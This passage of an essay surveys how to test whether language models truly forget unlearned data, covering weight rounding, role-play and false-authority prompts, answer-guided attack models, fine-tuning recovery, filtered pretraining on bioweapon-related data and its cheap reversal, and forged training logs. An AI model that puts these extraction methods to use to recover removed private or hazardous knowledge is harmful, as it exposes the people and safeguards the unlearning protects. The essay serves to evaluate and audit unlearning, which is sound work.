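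Q(w) = Δ · round(w/Δ), where Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1)

and N is the number of bits per weight. Suppose the largest weight in the group is 0.8 and N is 4, so that Δ is 0.1. If unlearning has moved a weight from 0.32 to 0.34, both values round to 0.3 and the edit disappears. With 8 bits, Δ is 0.00625. The two values become about 0.319 and 0.338, so the edit survives.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, rounded the weights of models that had unlearned BBC news articles or the Harry Potter novels. The unlearning methods were gradient ascent and negative preference optimisation, with and without training terms that protect the model's other abilities. With these terms, the unlearned models retained 21% of the targeted knowledge on average before rounding and 83% after rounding to 4 bits. For one version of gradient ascent applied to the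 novels, retention rose from 13% to about 89%.

The protective terms and the small learning rates that developers use for unlearning both keep the weights close to their original values. Common benchmarks use peak rates of 10⁻⁵ or less, whereas Meta trained Llama 3 8B with a peak rate of 3 × 10⁻⁴. Many of the changed weights therefore round to the same values as the original weights.

This is unusually clean evidence of suppression. Simple rounding depends only on the unlearned weights, so it cannot add information about the Harry Potter novels. The percentages are less exact because they measure word overlap between the model's answers and reference answers, which a good guess can also produce.

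If rounding does not bring the answers back, the edit may simply have been larger than a rounding step. Zhang and colleagues reduced the recovery by raising the learning rate and editing only the parts of the model most relevant to the forget set, though the results depended heavily on the settings. A developer could therefore pass this test by making larger changes without removing any more knowledge.

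### Persistent questioning

Testers who can see only a model's answers can still vary how they ask. The newest large study of this kind, *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues, 2026), reports a result that looks alarming. Microsoft publicised the study on 30 November 2026 in *Forgotten, or just hidden?*. The team, from the University of Massachusetts Amherst and Microsoft, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, on all 200 of TOFU's invented authors and then applied six unlearning methods.

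Two of the methods only add material to the prompt. Their forget quality, TOFU's measure of similarity to a clean reference model, fell almost to zero as the number of authors to forget grew. The researchers therefore attacked only the four methods that change the weights, using 40 questions about two authors. One language model wrote and revised the attacks, which included role play and false claims of authority. A second model gave each response a leakage score from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a leak.

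| Method | Forget quality | Responses counted as leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Negative preference optimisation (NPO) | 0.919 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | not given | 87.5% |

AltPO is a variant of NPO that also rewards plausible alternative answers. One method had almost perfect forget quality but leaked nearly as often as the model that had unlearned nothing.

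Gupta and colleagues did not attack a model that had never learned about the authors, and such a model might also have had a high leak rate. The judge gave a score of 0.739 to a response that called an author's parents an architect and a journalist, although the reference answer was a florist and a game developer. When one of the researchers checked ten responses by hand, two of the seven that the judge had counted as leaks were wrong answers. The judge had also missed a real leak, which it scored at 0.190. Some correct answers are also easy to guess. In the paper's main example, a model correctly says that Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born in Kuwait City.

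The leakage scores correlate strongly with ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap, but this does little to rule out guessing. In *What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (2026), which tests a larger Llama model on TOFU, the original model had ROUGE-L scores of 93 to 99 out of 100 on the authors to be forgotten, and a model retrained without them still scored 39 to 41. A plausible wrong answer repeats the author's name and much of the question, so it shares many words with the right one.

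Some of the leaks are certainly real. One model reproduced a whole sentence about how a father's artistic skills and a mother's knowledge of sociology had shaped an author's style, which no model would guess word for word. The leakage scores for different methods also hardly correlated (between −0.02 and 0.29). This suggests that the leaks were not all easy guesses, because questions with easily guessed answers should leak under every method. But an unreliable judge could also produce low correlations. The study therefore shows that the methods left knowledge behind, but not how much of the 72.8–84.3% was left over and how much a clean reference model would also have "leaked".

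The researchers also asked the same questions in seven other languages, without attacks, and counted only 2.95% of the responses as leaks. They give no figure for the original model, so we cannot tell whether it would have answered any better. The rate may be low because they again measured leaks by word overlap. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025) describes other studies in which unlearning in English did not carry over to other languages.

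### More attempts, more lucky hits

*REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to attack an unlearned model. The attacking model has the right answer and keeps improving its attacks based on how much each attempt reveals. This recovered up to 60% of the answers on TOFU and 93% on a sample of WMDP's biology questions, counting an answer as recovered if any attempt succeeded.

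Both choices can inflate the result. If a model with no knowledge guesses independently ten times among four options, it will pick the right one at least once for 1 − 0.75¹⁰, or 94%, of the questions. In practice, a model's repeated answers are far from independent, and two of the six unlearned models stayed at 31% and 33% under the same attack. Repeated guessing therefore does not raise every model's score to 93%, but measuring how much it raises a particular model's score would require a clean reference model.

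*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) uses a safer scoring method, running several attacks on the whole test and reporting the highest accuracy any one achieves. On WMDP's 1,273 biology questions, a model that guesses every time would reach a best score of only about 27% across ten attacks.

Testers need several attacks because results vary greatly between them. In *Does Machine Unlearning Truly Remove Model Knowledge?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared ways of questioning unlearned models by measuring how much of each reference answer the models reproduced. One model had learned to refuse questions about 30 famous people. Telling it to play an obedient assistant raised its score from 0.456 to 0.805, slightly above the original model's 0.794, so the refusals had hidden the knowledge without removing it.

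A gradient-ascent version of the same model scored 0.274. Adding related questions and answers to the prompt lowered this to 0.024, while a method that altered the activations raised it to 0.538. A tester who had tried only the added questions and answers would have concluded that the model knew almost nothing. For a TOFU model unlearned with negative preference optimisation, no method raised the score above 0.304, compared with 0.732 before unlearning. That might mean the knowledge had been removed, or only that none of these methods suited the model.

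### When the test supplies the answer

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue that many behavioural tests put new information into the model and then count it as knowledge the model already had. They also argue that the result often depends on how the tester asks for the answer. Existing tests may therefore make unlearning look better or worse than it is.

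Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the TOFU authors, ten for each. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions. Its accuracy on the rest rose significantly, although Microsoft had released the model before TOFU existed, so its original training could not have covered the authors.

Feng and colleagues attribute the gain to spurious correlations in the benchmark. The model may, for example, have learned a difference in style between right and wrong options, become better at answering multiple-choice questions, or used one fact about an author to infer another. The same training would also raise the score of an unlearned model, and a tester could easily mistake that gain for recovered knowledge.

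Their second target is an automated search for a string of 100 tokens that makes an unlearned model answer correctly when the tester places it before each question. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry

100 × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits.

Giving the right option for 55% of 1,300 questions takes about

1,300 × 2 × 0.55 = 1,430 bits,

so the string could in principle contain all the answers that the model gets right.

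This estimate shows only that the string has enough room for the answers. The search used fewer than ten questions, whose answers amount to at most 20 bits, so it could hardly have written hundreds of other answers into the string without another source. It did have one, because it also compared the unlearned model's activations with those of the original model.

Feng and colleagues trained a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP biology questions until it had memorised them, then used that copy and seven questions to search for a string. When they gave the string to the original model, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. The string may have passed on some of the copy's answers, or it may have helped the original model use what it already knew. Either way, the original model had not undergone unlearning, so a 14-point gain in an unlearned model does not by itself show that unlearning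 had hidden something.

The results also depended on the format of the answers. In one test of an unlearned model, the search raised accuracy to 53.9% when the researchers scored the model's top-ranked letter, but only to 26.3% when they had it write out the answer. Fine-tuning restored the letter scores of models unlearned with negative preference optimisation, but not their scores on the full text of the options. In the cybersecurity study, however, full answers had revealed knowledge that the letters did not, so neither format is always more sensitive.

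Even the ranking of methods can change with the answer format. Feng and colleagues measured how short a prompt could make a model produce a given answer, since a very short prompt suggests that the model has memorised the answer. When the model had to write out the biology answers, RMU lowered the success rate, while negative preference optimisation raised it above that of the original model. When the model had to give only the letter of the answer, both methods lowered the rate.

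They propose two principles. Minimal information injection requires a test to add as little information to the model as possible, and downstream task awareness requires it to cover the ways people will use the model. They want testers to state how much information an attack may add and to report results for several answer formats side by side. They also want testers to treat memorisation of a passage as clear but not necessary evidence that unlearning failed, since a model may retain the information in a passage without having it memorised.

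These objections do not affect all the evidence equally. Rounding a model's weights cannot teach it anything about the subject, so Zhang and colleagues' results stand. Deeb and Roger chose independent facts so that retraining would not teach the answers, and confirmed this for the birth years. Feng and colleagues themselves regard fine-tuning on retained data as stronger evidence than fine-tuning on the forget set. They cite an earlier experiment in which training on five examples of retained data, too few to teach hundreds of facts about biology, raised an RMU model's biology score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original 64.4%.

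The objections are stronger against attacks guided by the right answer and against high leak rates measured without a clean reference model. In those cases, the tests have not settled whether unlearning worked.

### Comparing three models

A tester can settle much of this by running the same test on three models: the original, the unlearned model and a clean reference model. Suppose a developer says that it has removed the birthplaces of 800 novelists, including Brandvold. The tester fine-tunes each model on 400 of the birthplaces, then asks four-option multiple-choice questions about the other 400. The table shows four possible outcomes, with invented scores from before and after the fine-tuning.

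| What the result indicates | Original | Unlearned | Clean reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppression | 90% → 92% | 27% → 84% | 28% → 31% |
| Consistent with removal | 90% → 92% | 27% → 32% | 28% → 31% |
| Uninformative: training teaches the answers | 90% → 92% | 27% → 84% | 28% → 82% |
| Uninformative: training destroys knowledge | 90% → 35% | 27% → 32% | 28% → 31% |

Before the fine-tuning, the unlearned model has the same score in every row, and that score is close to the clean reference model's. It would pass a test of its outputs alone each time.

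In the first row, fine-tuning raises the unlearned model's score by 57 points and the clean reference model's by only 3. The training cannot have supplied the missing birthplaces, so they were still in the unlearned weights. In the third row, the unlearned model improves just as much, but so does the clean reference model, perhaps because the wrong options were easy to spot. This test therefore cannot show whether the unlearned model still holds the birthplaces.

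The last row shows why the original model must be tested too. Its score collapses after the fine-tuning, which was evidently harsh enough to wipe out knowledge the model certainly had. In that case, the unlearned model's low score is not evidence of removal.

The recovery rate used by Deeb and Roger would be 91% in three of the four rows (84/92 in two of them and 32/35 in the last), although only the first row shows suppression. A better measure also takes the clean reference model into account:

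(u − c) / (o − c),

where u, o and c are the scores of the unlearned, original and clean models after fine-tuning. In the first row this is 53/61, or 87%, and in the second it is 1/61, or 2%. In the other two rows the original and clean models end up only 10 and 4 points apart, so sampling error could change the result completely and the tester should not report it.

Even the second row leaves some doubt. With 400 questions per model, the difference between 32% and 31% has a margin of error of about 6.4 points. The unlearned model could really be 7.4 points ahead of the clean one, which is 12% of the original model's advantage, or about 48 of the 400 birthplaces. The result also covers only this kind of fine-tuning. A pass would be stronger evidence if the tester also fine-tuned a copy of the model in which they had deliberately hidden some birthplaces, as Deeb and Roger did with birth years,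 to confirm that the fine-tuning can bring hidden facts back.

A clean reference model, one that never learned the facts, is hard to obtain, and Shankar and colleagues note that existing evaluations rely on substitutes. Such a model is easy to make only when the facts were learned by fine-tuning, and removing those facts may be the least typical case. For knowledge from pretraining, a developer would have to filter the facts out of the data before training began.

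### A test with a clean reference model

A study of private information comes closest to the full comparison. In *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026) invented 400 people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. Such details suit a test of unlearning because nobody can infer one person's postcode from another's. They fine-tuned two open models until the models gave every answer correctly, then unlearned one kind of detail for a few of the people. The clean reference model received the same fine-tuning without the details to be forgotten.

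After one form of gradient ascent, a model wrote nonsense when asked for the postcodes, which gave it a perfect forget score. For each position in a postcode, the researchers then picked the character that the model rated least likely among the letters or digits that could appear there. This recovered nearly 97% of the supposedly forgotten postcodes, because gradient ascent had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking.

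Their measure for postcodes counts matching characters, so the 97% probably refers to characters, not complete postcodes. It also comes from only five people, whose postcodes contain 30 characters in total. But picking characters at random would get about 7% right, so luck cannot explain the result. When the researchers ran the same test on the clean reference model, its postcode score did not change, and its scores for the other details stayed near chance. The test itself therefore did not teach the model the postcodes, and the results fit the pattern of suppression.

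The result also shows that an unlearned model can give the correct answer too rarely. A clean reference model should not rate the correct postcode lower than any other, so a model that gives the correct postcode less often than chance would predict still holds information about it.

Knowledge was just as easy to recover from a model trained to refuse. Its error on years of birth was 0.82, on a scale where 1 means at least 20 years off or no year at all. When it could choose only among possible years, the error fell to 0.03, or an average of about seven months. Random guessing would give about 0.49. Rounding the weights recovered little by itself, although it had recovered so much about news articles and novels.

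Negative preference optimisation resisted recovery best. For models unlearned with it, the researchers picked the most likely of the permitted characters instead of the least likely, but recovered little. They then had such a model list its most likely postcodes, and compared the one closest to the true postcode with the closest from an equally long list of random postcodes. For lists of ten or more, the model's postcode was always closer, and insurance numbers gave a similar result. An auditor who had looked only at the most likely characters might have missed these traces.

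## Can removal be certified without understanding the model?

Even if a model passes every behavioural test an auditor runs, a different test might still reveal the removed knowledge. A developer can also offer a record of how it made the model. If Ilse Brandvold's biography never influenced the weights, the auditor doesn't need to interpret them to establish that the biography has no effect on the model. But the auditor has to trust the record or find a way to check it, and the model may still output her birthplace if it appeared in other training data.

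### Retraining all or part of a model

The most direct method is to delete the biography and train again from scratch, which satisfies the retraining claim by construction. SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training) reduces the computation this takes. As Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) describe it in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, the developer splits the training data into separate shards, trains one network on each and combines their predictions. When someone asks for a deletion, the developer retrains only the network whose shard held the data.

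With 20 shards, a single deletion takes about a twentieth of the computation of full retraining. The saving shrinks as requests accumulate. If 20 people's records lie in random shards and the developer handles the requests together, it has to retrain on average 20 × (1 − 0.95²⁰), or about 13, of the 20 networks. With 100 people, it has to retrain nearly all 20 networks.

SISA suits small classifiers better than language models because each of its 20 networks learns from only a twentieth of the data, and every answer requires running all of them. It also depends on a complete forget set, since the magazine interview about Brandvold's childhood may be in another shard.

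### Certified removal

Certified removal replaces retraining with an edit that takes little compute and a proof that the result is close enough to what retraining would have produced. Chuan Guo and colleagues introduced it for linear models in 2020. The guarantee is the (ε, δ) inequality from the definition of unlearning, which limits how much the probability of any outcome can differ between an edited model and a retrained one.

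In a simple example, a model has a single weight w, trained to minimise the sum of (w − x)²/2 over ten numbers x whose mean is 5, so the best w is 5. To remove the number 14, the method computes the slope of the remaining loss at w = 5, which is 9, divides it by the curvature, also 9, and lowers w by the result, 1. The new w is 4, exactly the mean of the other nine numbers.

For most losses this calculation, called a Newton step, is only approximate and leaves a slope of some length γ. If the loss curves upward by at least λ in every direction, the edited weights lie within Δ = γ/λ of the retrained ones. Random noise can then hide the remaining difference. The original method puts the noise into the training objective, but the arithmetic is simpler if the developer adds it to the weights of both models. A standard result for Gaussian noise requires a standard deviation on each weight of

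σ = Δ · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, σ is about 31 times Δ.

The assumptions behind this argument do not hold for large networks. Their loss has many minima, and in some directions it is flat or curves downward, so there is no positive λ. A small slope therefore does not show that the edited weights are near the retrained ones. Even if someone could prove a value for Δ, it would have to be tiny. Suppose a typical weight in a seven-billion-parameter model is about 0.02 and the model tolerates noise of 0.002 on each weight. Then Δ, the distance across all seven billion weights together, could be at most about 0.00006, which is a typical difference of less than a billionth per weight.

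*Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) cites several attempts from 2025 to certify unlearning for neural networks and other nonconvex functions. One, Rewind-to-Delete, goes back to an earlier checkpoint and continues training on the retained data. This method does not require convexity, but the noise it adds must still be small enough to leave a large model useful.

A developer can also train with differential privacy from the start, which limits how much any one document can change the distribution of trained models. The guarantee then covers deleting a document without editing the model, but it weakens as more documents are deleted. If ε is 0.1 for one document, it is 100 for a thousand. The probability of an outcome could then differ by a factor of e¹⁰⁰, which is too loose a bound to be useful. This approach might work for one biography, but it is unlikely to work for everything a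 model learned about virology.

### Leaving the data out from the start

A developer that knows in advance what knowledge a model should lack can filter the relevant documents out of the data before pretraining. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) did this in *Deep Ignorance* for models with 6.9 billion parameters. They had a language model list key terms from 24,453 documents related to biological threats. About 92% of the pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged, and the researchers removed the rest. For the last phase of training, they also tried a less strict version that used a classifier to review the flagged documents and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

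The filtered models scored no better than chance on questions about biological threats when they rated each full answer separately, and they lost no unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens of threat-related text, over ten times as much as models protected after training withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text quickly undid the protections added after training but did not change the filtered models' biology scores. These results are what we would expect if the knowledge were absent rather than suppressed.

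In the University of Oxford (2025) announcement, Casper said that the model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That claim now looks too strong, because Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that someone with a suitable dataset could reverse the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for less than $100.

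Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK's AI Security Institute, tested filtering on protein language models, which predict hidden amino acids in a protein much as a language model predicts words. They trained models of five sizes, with and without viral proteins and their close relatives in the training data. At 650 million parameters, filtering raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.161, while the loss on other proteins changed by no more than 0.008 at any size. But the damage was uneven. In a filtered model with three billion parameters, one family, the retroviruses, accounted for about three quarters of it.

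The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the missing proteins until they matched unfiltered models of the same size. The table shows how much training this took for one group of viral proteins. An exaFLOP is 10¹⁸ arithmetic operations, and the last column is based on the common estimate that training takes six operations per parameter per token.

| Parameters | Computation to recover | Approximate cost | Share of pretraining |
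|---|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 exaFLOPs | $1–1.50 | 0.10–0.16% |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 exaFLOPs | $14–15 | 0.33–0.37% |
| 3 billion | 14–24 exaFLOPs | $47–79 | 0.25–0.42% |

The AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) therefore describes filtering as effective and selective, but not necessarily durable. A filtered model is itself a clean reference model, so the fine-tuning taught it what the filter had left out rather than exposing knowledge that had survived in the weights. It learned quickly because it had already learned a great deal about proteins in general. Recovery took at most about 1.4 billion tokens, whereas the unfiltered models had processed roughly 15 billion tokens of the proteins that the filter removed, assuming those were of average length.

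Removal in the strict sense therefore offers little protection when an attacker can cheaply teach the model the missing knowledge. The protection depends on whether the attacker can get the data, and the cost estimates leave out the work of finding and preparing them. Most of the relevant data for proteins are public, but the data for some weapons knowledge may not be.

### Knowing what the data no longer contain

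A model may still learn what was in the documents filtered out of its training data, partly because filters make mistakes. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained models at Anthropic without documents that a classifier had flagged as containing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on harmful questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so two thirds of the model's advantage over guessing remained.

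Some of that remainder may come from documents the filter missed, and some from permitted science. Some may not be knowledge at all, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the public biology questions. How well a filter will work is also hard to predict. When Chen and colleagues combined their chosen classifier with the one that did best on artificial test documents, the filtering got worse and the score on harmful questions rose slightly. They did not test whether fine-tuning would undo the filtering.

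A model can also infer some of the missing knowledge from data that the filter allows. Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned a filtered three-billion-parameter model to predict the effects of mutations, using measurements from non-viral proteins only. Its average correlation with measurements on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, which closed 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. However, the same fine-tuning also improved the unfiltered model, so the gap between the two narrowed by only about a fifth, from about 0.116 to 0.091. Most of the filtered model's gain seems to have come from getting better at the task in general.

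Another result suggests that models often cannot infer removed knowledge from the permitted data. When researchers removed data on only some families of viruses, the models still performed poorly on those families, despite having learned from many others. How much a model can infer must depend on the subject. A model cannot work out a stranger's postcode, but it might derive a dangerous laboratory technique from several harmless ones.

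Scale, a company that supplies data for training and testing AI, describes research suggesting that harmful knowledge may persist in the hidden layers of biological models even when developers filtered the training data. If so, the models must have inferred the knowledge from other sequences or learned it from data the filters missed.

Finally, a user can put the missing information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions about biological threats, each based on the abstract of a scientific paper. Their filtered models did well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking, a method that scrambles activations on harmful text, made the models fail even with the abstract, but no combination of defenses withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied abstract. A filtered model that can search the web can therefore still find and use the missing information in practice,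 although a person with the same search tool might not need the model.

### Copying a model into a fresh network

It is too late to filter the training data of a model that already exists, but the model can be edited and then distilled into a fresh network. In the toy networks, this was the only method that replaced the code for the erased clause. Lee, Foote and colleagues tried it on language models in 2025. O'Brien and colleagues call that work a proof of concept, with models of up to 500 million parameters and attacks of up to 500 fine-tuning steps, so it does not show how distilled models would fare at larger scales.

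This method offers assurance because the second model learns from the first only through prompts and outputs, which an auditor can check. But those outputs may carry suppressed knowledge. If gradient ascent has pushed the correct characters of a postcode to the bottom of the first model's ranking, a new network trained to copy the full list of probabilities on the same questions will copy that ranking too, and the ranking can reveal the postcode. The developer can avoid this by leaving out every prompt about the people concerned, but that again requires knowing what belongs in the forget set.

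Another approach trains the original model so that dangerous knowledge collects in a small group of weights, which the developer can later delete. As Maiwald and colleagues point out, this yields two models, one with the capability for trusted users and one without it for everyone else. Confidence in the removal also depends on the training process, because the developer has to show that the knowledge did not spread to the other weights.

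### Why the weights cannot prove how they arose

Procedures like these reassure an auditor only if the developer followed them. Thudi and colleagues argue that a simpler check, inspecting the finished weights alone, cannot prove that training left out particular data.

Their argument is that different batches of training examples can change a model's weights in the same way. At each step, the training algorithm computes how each example in a batch would change the weights, then applies the average. Suppose one batch holds Brandvold's biography, which would lower a certain weight by 5 units, and another passage, which would lower it by 3. The average is 4. Two unrelated passages that would lower the weight by 2 and 6 have the same average and lead to the same checkpoint. A developer could therefore keep its model unchanged, replace the first pair with the second in the training log, and present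 the log as proof of retraining.

Thudi and colleagues call this forging. A verifier can check a log by repeating its steps and comparing each result with the next recorded checkpoint. The verifier must allow a small error, because computers round numbers slightly differently from run to run. The forged log passes if every step stays within that error.

They prove that suitable replacements exist when batches are large enough. Let s² be the total variance of the changes that individual examples call for. By Chebyshev's inequality, the average over b random examples lies more than t from the overall mean with a probability of at most

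s² / (bt²).

With s² = 1, t = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this is 1%. Two batches within t of the mean are within 2t of each other, so one can stand in for the other. In an experiment with a small network that recognises handwritten digits, the researchers drew random batches excluding a chosen image and kept the one that best reproduced the original step. With 1,000 images per batch, the error was about 10⁻⁶.

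If training with the biography and training without it can produce the same weights, then "trained without the biography" is not a property of the weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that a developer can claim only to have run a particular procedure, and that an outside party has to check that it did. This also applies to certified removal, because its guarantee describes the procedure rather than any single checkpoint the procedure produces.

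The argument is about where the weights came from, so it undermines proofs of the retraining claim. A developer can still fail a recovery test, because a model that recites Brandvold's biography contains it, whatever the training log shows. The theorem also assumes that the replacement examples come from the same source as the originals. That is reasonable for one biography among millions of documents, but a developer that must delete all of virology would have no virology documents left to use as replacements.

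*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) found that existing forgeries are also easy to catch. The researchers measured the error that arises when someone honestly repeats a training step, and the error in forged steps was often several orders of magnitude larger. A verifier who allows only the honest amount of error would reject those forgeries. Perfect forgeries may exist in theory, but the replacement data must be valid, such as images with pixel values between 0 and 255. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding such data may be computationally infeasible even for simple models.

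A carefully checked log is therefore decent evidence against known methods of forgery, but it is unwieldy for a large model. If each checkpoint takes 14 gigabytes and training takes 500,000 steps, a complete log fills 7 petabytes, and an auditor would probably repeat only a sample of the steps. If the biography appeared in 20 steps and the developer forged only those, an auditor who repeated 1,000 random steps would have about a 4% chance of checking at least one of them.

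Cryptography could replace some of the trust. *zkUnlearner* (2025) uses a zero-knowledge proof, which can convince an auditor, without revealing the data, that a computation followed the stated steps. It also includes defences against two known ways of forging batches. Such a proof could show that the developer ran the unlearning procedure on the listed documents, but not that the list included the magazine interview or that the procedure removes what it should.

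### What an outside auditor can see

Many people who ask for a deletion will never see a training log. Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, ask what evidence a developer could give them instead. They propose comparing the probabilities that the original and the unlearned model give to a text. For a text of T tokens, the gap is

G = (1/T) Σ [log p₀(token) − log pᵤ(token)],

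where p₀ comes from the original model and pᵤ from the unlearned one. They call a deletion auditable if G is reliably larger for the forget set than for retained data. A large gap can also betray the deletion to outsiders, who may notice that the model behaves oddly on certain subjects. Of the 11 unlearning methods the researchers tested on TOFU, none was auditable while also forgetting thoroughly, preserving other knowledge and hiding which data it had unlearned.

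Their solution first uses extra training to push the gap on the forget set towards at least 6, where the deleted text is on average about 400 times less probable per token. To hide this gap from users, the deployed system then drafts each reply with the original model. If the gap indicates that a draft contains deleted material, the system discards it and drafts another without the same words.

This method gives evidence that the model was edited, but hardly any that the information was removed. Only someone with both models can compute the gap between them, which in practice means the developer. The extra training optimises the same score that the audit uses, so a high score shows only that the developer made certain text less probable. The system also still runs the original model, which contains everything the user wanted deleted.

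A developer can deceive checks that look only at a model's outputs, so Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, compare internal representations. Their auditor runs the original and the unlearned model in an environment that reveals activations, but not the weights or the training log. For each example in the forget set, and for a matched group of retained examples, the auditor measures four changes between the models:

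- which units are most active
- the direction of the activation vector
- which reference examples have the most similar vectors
- how well the example still fits among others of its class

For each measurement, the auditor compares the difference between the two groups with the differences that arise when the examples are randomly shuffled between them. The final score is the second largest of the four standardised results, so it is high only if at least two results are high. If the results are 5, 3, 0.2 and −1, the score is 3. On image classifiers, this method was right 98.9% of the time when the request covered a whole class and 94.9% of the time when it covered individual images.

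These figures assume that the developer provides the true original model and that the environment reports activations accurately. More importantly, the method detects whether activations changed more on the forget set than elsewhere. RMU would probably pass easily because it scrambles those activations, even though it leaves much of the knowledge recoverable.

### How many deletions one audit can tell apart

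Even an honest auditor with good access can miss a real deletion. In *On the Limits of Observability for Evaluating Coverage in Machine Unlearning*, Luo, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained 502 models across two datasets, leaving out one training example at a time, so they knew each deletion was real. They then ran a membership inference test, which tries to tell whether a given example was in the training data. With a strict limit on false alarms, the test missed many of the deletions. In one analysis, 7.8% of the examples became detectable only when the test could use more of the model's activations.

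A single training example may change a model so little that there is almost nothing to detect. Missing such a small change does no harm by itself, but an auditor cannot certify a deletion with a test that fails to recognise real ones.

Luo and colleagues also prove a limit on how many deletions one set of measurements can tell apart. Suppose an auditor computes d numbers from a model before and after a deletion. Each of n possible deletions gets its own score, a weighted sum of those same d numbers. The score should be at least a when its own target is gone, and between −b and b when a different target is. With ρ = b/a, this is possible for all n targets only if

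d ≥ n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ²).

To see why, write the scores in an n × n table, with a row for each deletion and a column for each score, and scale the columns so that every diagonal entry is 1. The other entries then lie between −ρ and ρ. Because all the scores use the same d numbers, the rank of the table (its number of independent rows) is at most d. For any square matrix, the squared sum of the diagonal is at most the rank times the sum of all the squared entries. Here that means

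n² ≤ d · (n + n(n − 1)ρ²),

and rearranging gives the limit.

For a million targets and ρ = 0.1, the auditor needs at least 100 numbers. For ρ = 0.01, the minimum is 9,901, more than the 4,096 in one activation vector from Llama-2-7B. If the scores may not overlap at all, the minimum is a million. Meeting the minimum does not guarantee success. The earlier calculation with random directions suggests that about 5,500 numbers would be enough at ρ = 0.1, but only if each deletion moved those numbers in its own random direction.

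The limit applies only to scores that are weighted sums of shared measurements. An auditor can collect more measurements from other layers and prompts, or combine them nonlinearly. An auditor who cares only about Brandvold can design a test for her alone. The limit matters most for a general-purpose audit meant to work for anyone who might request a deletion.

How the auditor summarises the measurements can matter as much as how many there are. In a synthetic test, Luo and colleagues trained small models on 256 combinations of colour and shape, leaving one combination out each time. An auditor could not reliably identify any of the deletions by counting colours and shapes separately in 1,020 outputs, but identified all 256 by counting the combinations in the same outputs.

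A score can also miss a partial deletion. If a request names both Brandvold's biography and the magazine interview, and the developer deletes only the biography, a score that responds to the biography alone would still indicate success. Comparisons with deletions that involve neither document would not reveal the error. Luo and colleagues tested this with all 120 pairs from a set of 16 items. Scores for every pair could meet a limit of ρ = 0.25 when compared only with unrelated deletions, but none could once the comparisons included deletions of just one item from the pair.

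### What data protection authorities ask

European data protection authorities do not ask for a mathematical certificate. In Opinion 28/2024, adopted in December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, says they should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. If it is, data protection law no longer applies to the model itself. The Board does not accept that every such model is anonymous.

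A model qualifies only if the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set directly from the model is insignificant. The likelihood of obtaining such data through queries, intentionally or not, must also be insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. The query condition resembles the output claim, and the extraction condition resembles the recovery claim with a limit on the attacker's effort. Neither condition requires the model to match a retrained one.

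The Board expects developers to document how they chose and filtered the training data, what they did to make individuals harder to identify, and how the model withstood attacks such as membership inference and attempts to reconstruct training data. If a developer processed personal data unlawfully, an authority can order it to erase the data concerned or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or the model itself.

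Whether an attack is reasonably likely depends on its cost and on the available technology, so a model that passes one year may fail the next if someone publishes a cheaper attack. People routinely round the weights of published models to 4 bits, so a published checkpoint that reveals phone numbers after such rounding would be hard to defend.
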